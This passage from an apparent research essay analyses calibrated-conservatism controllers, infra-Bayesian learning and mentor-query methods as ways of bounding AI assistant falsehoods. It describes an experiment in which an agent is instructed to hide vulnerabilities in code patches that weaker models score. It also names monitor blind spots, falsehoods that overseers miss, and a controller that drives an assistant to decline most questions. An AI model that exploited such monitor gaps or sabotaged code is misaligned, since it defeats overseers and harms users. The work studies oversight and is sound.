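A bad outcome raises $\lambda$ sharply, and each safe round lowers it a little. Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs every advantage the agent sees, so it always chooses the fallback and has no loss. Caution can therefore never rise more than one step beyond $\bar\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds shows that the total loss equals $bT + (\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/\eta$, where $\lambda_T$ is the caution after the last round, and hence

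$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t \le b + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chooses, and it has no term for the best policy in the class. If verdicts arrive up to $D$ rounds late, the numerator increases by $D$. Random errors in the verdicts add a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. An AI agent wrote three patches for each, and for about half the repairs they told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The fallback was a quick, minimal patch. Ten weaker models scored the patches, each given only the patch and a few project files.

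| Setting | Patches chosen with a hidden vulnerability | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller came close to its targets, but with a 5% target it lost most of the improvement the agent could make over the fallback. The loss was smaller in a text-based adventure game. With a 15% target, the agent broke ethical rules in 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and earned about the same reward. In the software test, the controller also received verdicts that were always correct, because the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged.

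A deployed controller receives only the overseer's verdicts, so the bound on the true dishonesty rate is roughly $b$ plus the undetected share $U$. Each missed falsehood relaxes the controller as if the answer had been true. It is worse if all the overseers score some kind of false answer exactly like the fallback, because the penalty for that kind of answer is then zero and no value of $\lambda$ excludes it. The controller would keep raising $\lambda$ until the assistant declined to answer most other questions, and the falsehoods would continue.

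Overman and Bayati also note that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Because the controller becomes less cautious after every safe round, it tends to use its whole allowance, so a firm that sets a target of 1% should expect about 1%.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop infra-Bayesian learning in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses cannot capture the whole world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each policy the agent might follow. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis $H$ gives a set of distributions, $H(\pi)$, and leaves open which one applies in any round, even if an opponent chooses it. The value of the hypothesis is the reward that the agent can secure in the worst case:

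$$V_H = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in H(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{reward}].$$

For any true hypothesis $H$ in its class, the agent is guaranteed a total reward over $T$ rounds of at least $T\,V_H$ minus a regret that grows more slowly than $T$. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies within its set, even if it specifies very little.

In a simple version of the algorithm, for rounds without lasting effects, the agent optimistically follows the best policy of the remaining hypothesis with the highest value. It drops the hypothesis if the average reward falls clearly below that value. A true hypothesis passes this test with high probability. If a false hypothesis has a higher value, its policy either earns that value, which does no harm, or earns less, and the agent soon drops the hypothesis. With $N$ hypotheses, the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic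 factors.

Suppose the firm assigns a loss of 1 to a falsehood and 0.25 to declining. Under one hypothesis, at least 80% of questions concern bolts and the assistant answers at least 95% of those truthfully. The hypothesis includes no information about soil. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss is to answer questions about bolts and decline the rest, for an average loss of at most $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.09$. If the hypothesis is true, the assistant's average loss approaches 0.09 or less, even if none of its hypotheses describes soil mechanics correctly.

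This removes the need for an accurate model of the world. The maximum in $V_H$ still covers only the available policies, so if each of them must answer every question and the best is wrong 3% of the time, no true hypothesis can guarantee a loss below 3%. If the only true hypotheses are vague, the agent may be guaranteed no more than it would get by always declining. If every hypothesis is false, it has no guarantee. The agent also has to act on a false hypothesis to refute it, so irreversible mistakes need a separate safeguard. Kosoy and Appel's general regret bounds don't account for how much computation the learner needs.

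### The methods compared

| Method | What replaces an honest policy in the class | Bound | Price | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on disagreement | A policy that rarely departs from the expert in either environment, and a safe way to stop | Extra loss of about $\Delta + 2\sqrt{\Delta}$ with unlimited data | Needless stops, up to the same share | Long jobs, or errors that all plausible policies share |
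| Asking a mentor, with Hedge | A mentor whose policy is in a known, simple class | Added risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | Up to about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions | Mentor outside the class, or many features |
| Asking a mentor, Bayesian | A true model of the mentor among the most probable ones | No action on its own more likely than from the mentor | Questions whenever the models differ | No model is right |
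| Calibrated conservatism | A harmless fallback, overseers who can tell it from other actions, and observed losses | Target rate plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$ | Frequent use of the fallback | Falsehoods that the overseers miss |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | A true hypothesis about part of the world | Worst-case value of that hypothesis | Pessimism and heavy computation | True hypotheses too vague, or none true |

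Only the Hedge version of asking a mentor and its Bayesian counterpart still assume something close to the original form of realizability, namely that the learner can represent the mentor. Calibrated conservatism departs furthest from realizability and is the easiest to apply to an existing assistant.

### A 3% shortfall with a fallback

Suppose the best policy the firm can train asserts a falsehood on 3% of a million questions. Hedge's certificate allowed about 32,600 falsehoods. Suppose the assistant can now pass any question to an engineer who is always right, and a controller sets its caution. If the assistant never values answering over passing by more than 1 point, and every answer has a penalty of at least 0.05, then $\bar\lambda$ is at most 20. With a step size of 0.3 and no caution at the start, the bound allows at most 68 falsehoods beyond the target. The total is therefore at most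 10,068 for a target of 1% and 1,068 for a target of 0.1%.

The bound does not limit how many questions the engineer will have to answer. If answering is always worth the same to the assistant, the controller in effect sends the engineer every question whose penalty exceeds some threshold, so how many it sends depends on how well the penalties separate false answers from true ones. The table gives the share of questions sent to the engineer for three kinds of overseers. In the middle row, the penalties of true and false answers follow bell curves on some scale, with the average for false answers two standard deviations higher.

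| Overseers | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every falsehood a higher penalty than any true answer | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.99% |
| Separate them by two standard deviations | 7.7% | 45% | 77% |
| Cannot tell them apart | 67% | 97% | 99.7% |

With the fallback, the firm can meet Christiano's goal despite the 3% shortfall, up to the constant factor. But with the middling overseers, the engineer would answer almost half the questions in a deployment of one million, where the target is 0.1%. In a deployment of 100 million, where the target is 0.01%, the engineer would answer more than three quarters. A longer deployment makes the goal stricter, so the assistant answers a smaller share of the questions.

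The firm can check the result by auditing a random sample of the questions that the assistant chose to answer rather than pass on. With the 0.1% target and the middling overseers, it should expect about 0.18% of those answers to be false, or 18 in an audit of 10,000. If it finds 100 false answers, the everyday overseer is missing most of the falsehoods, and the controller has been too lenient.
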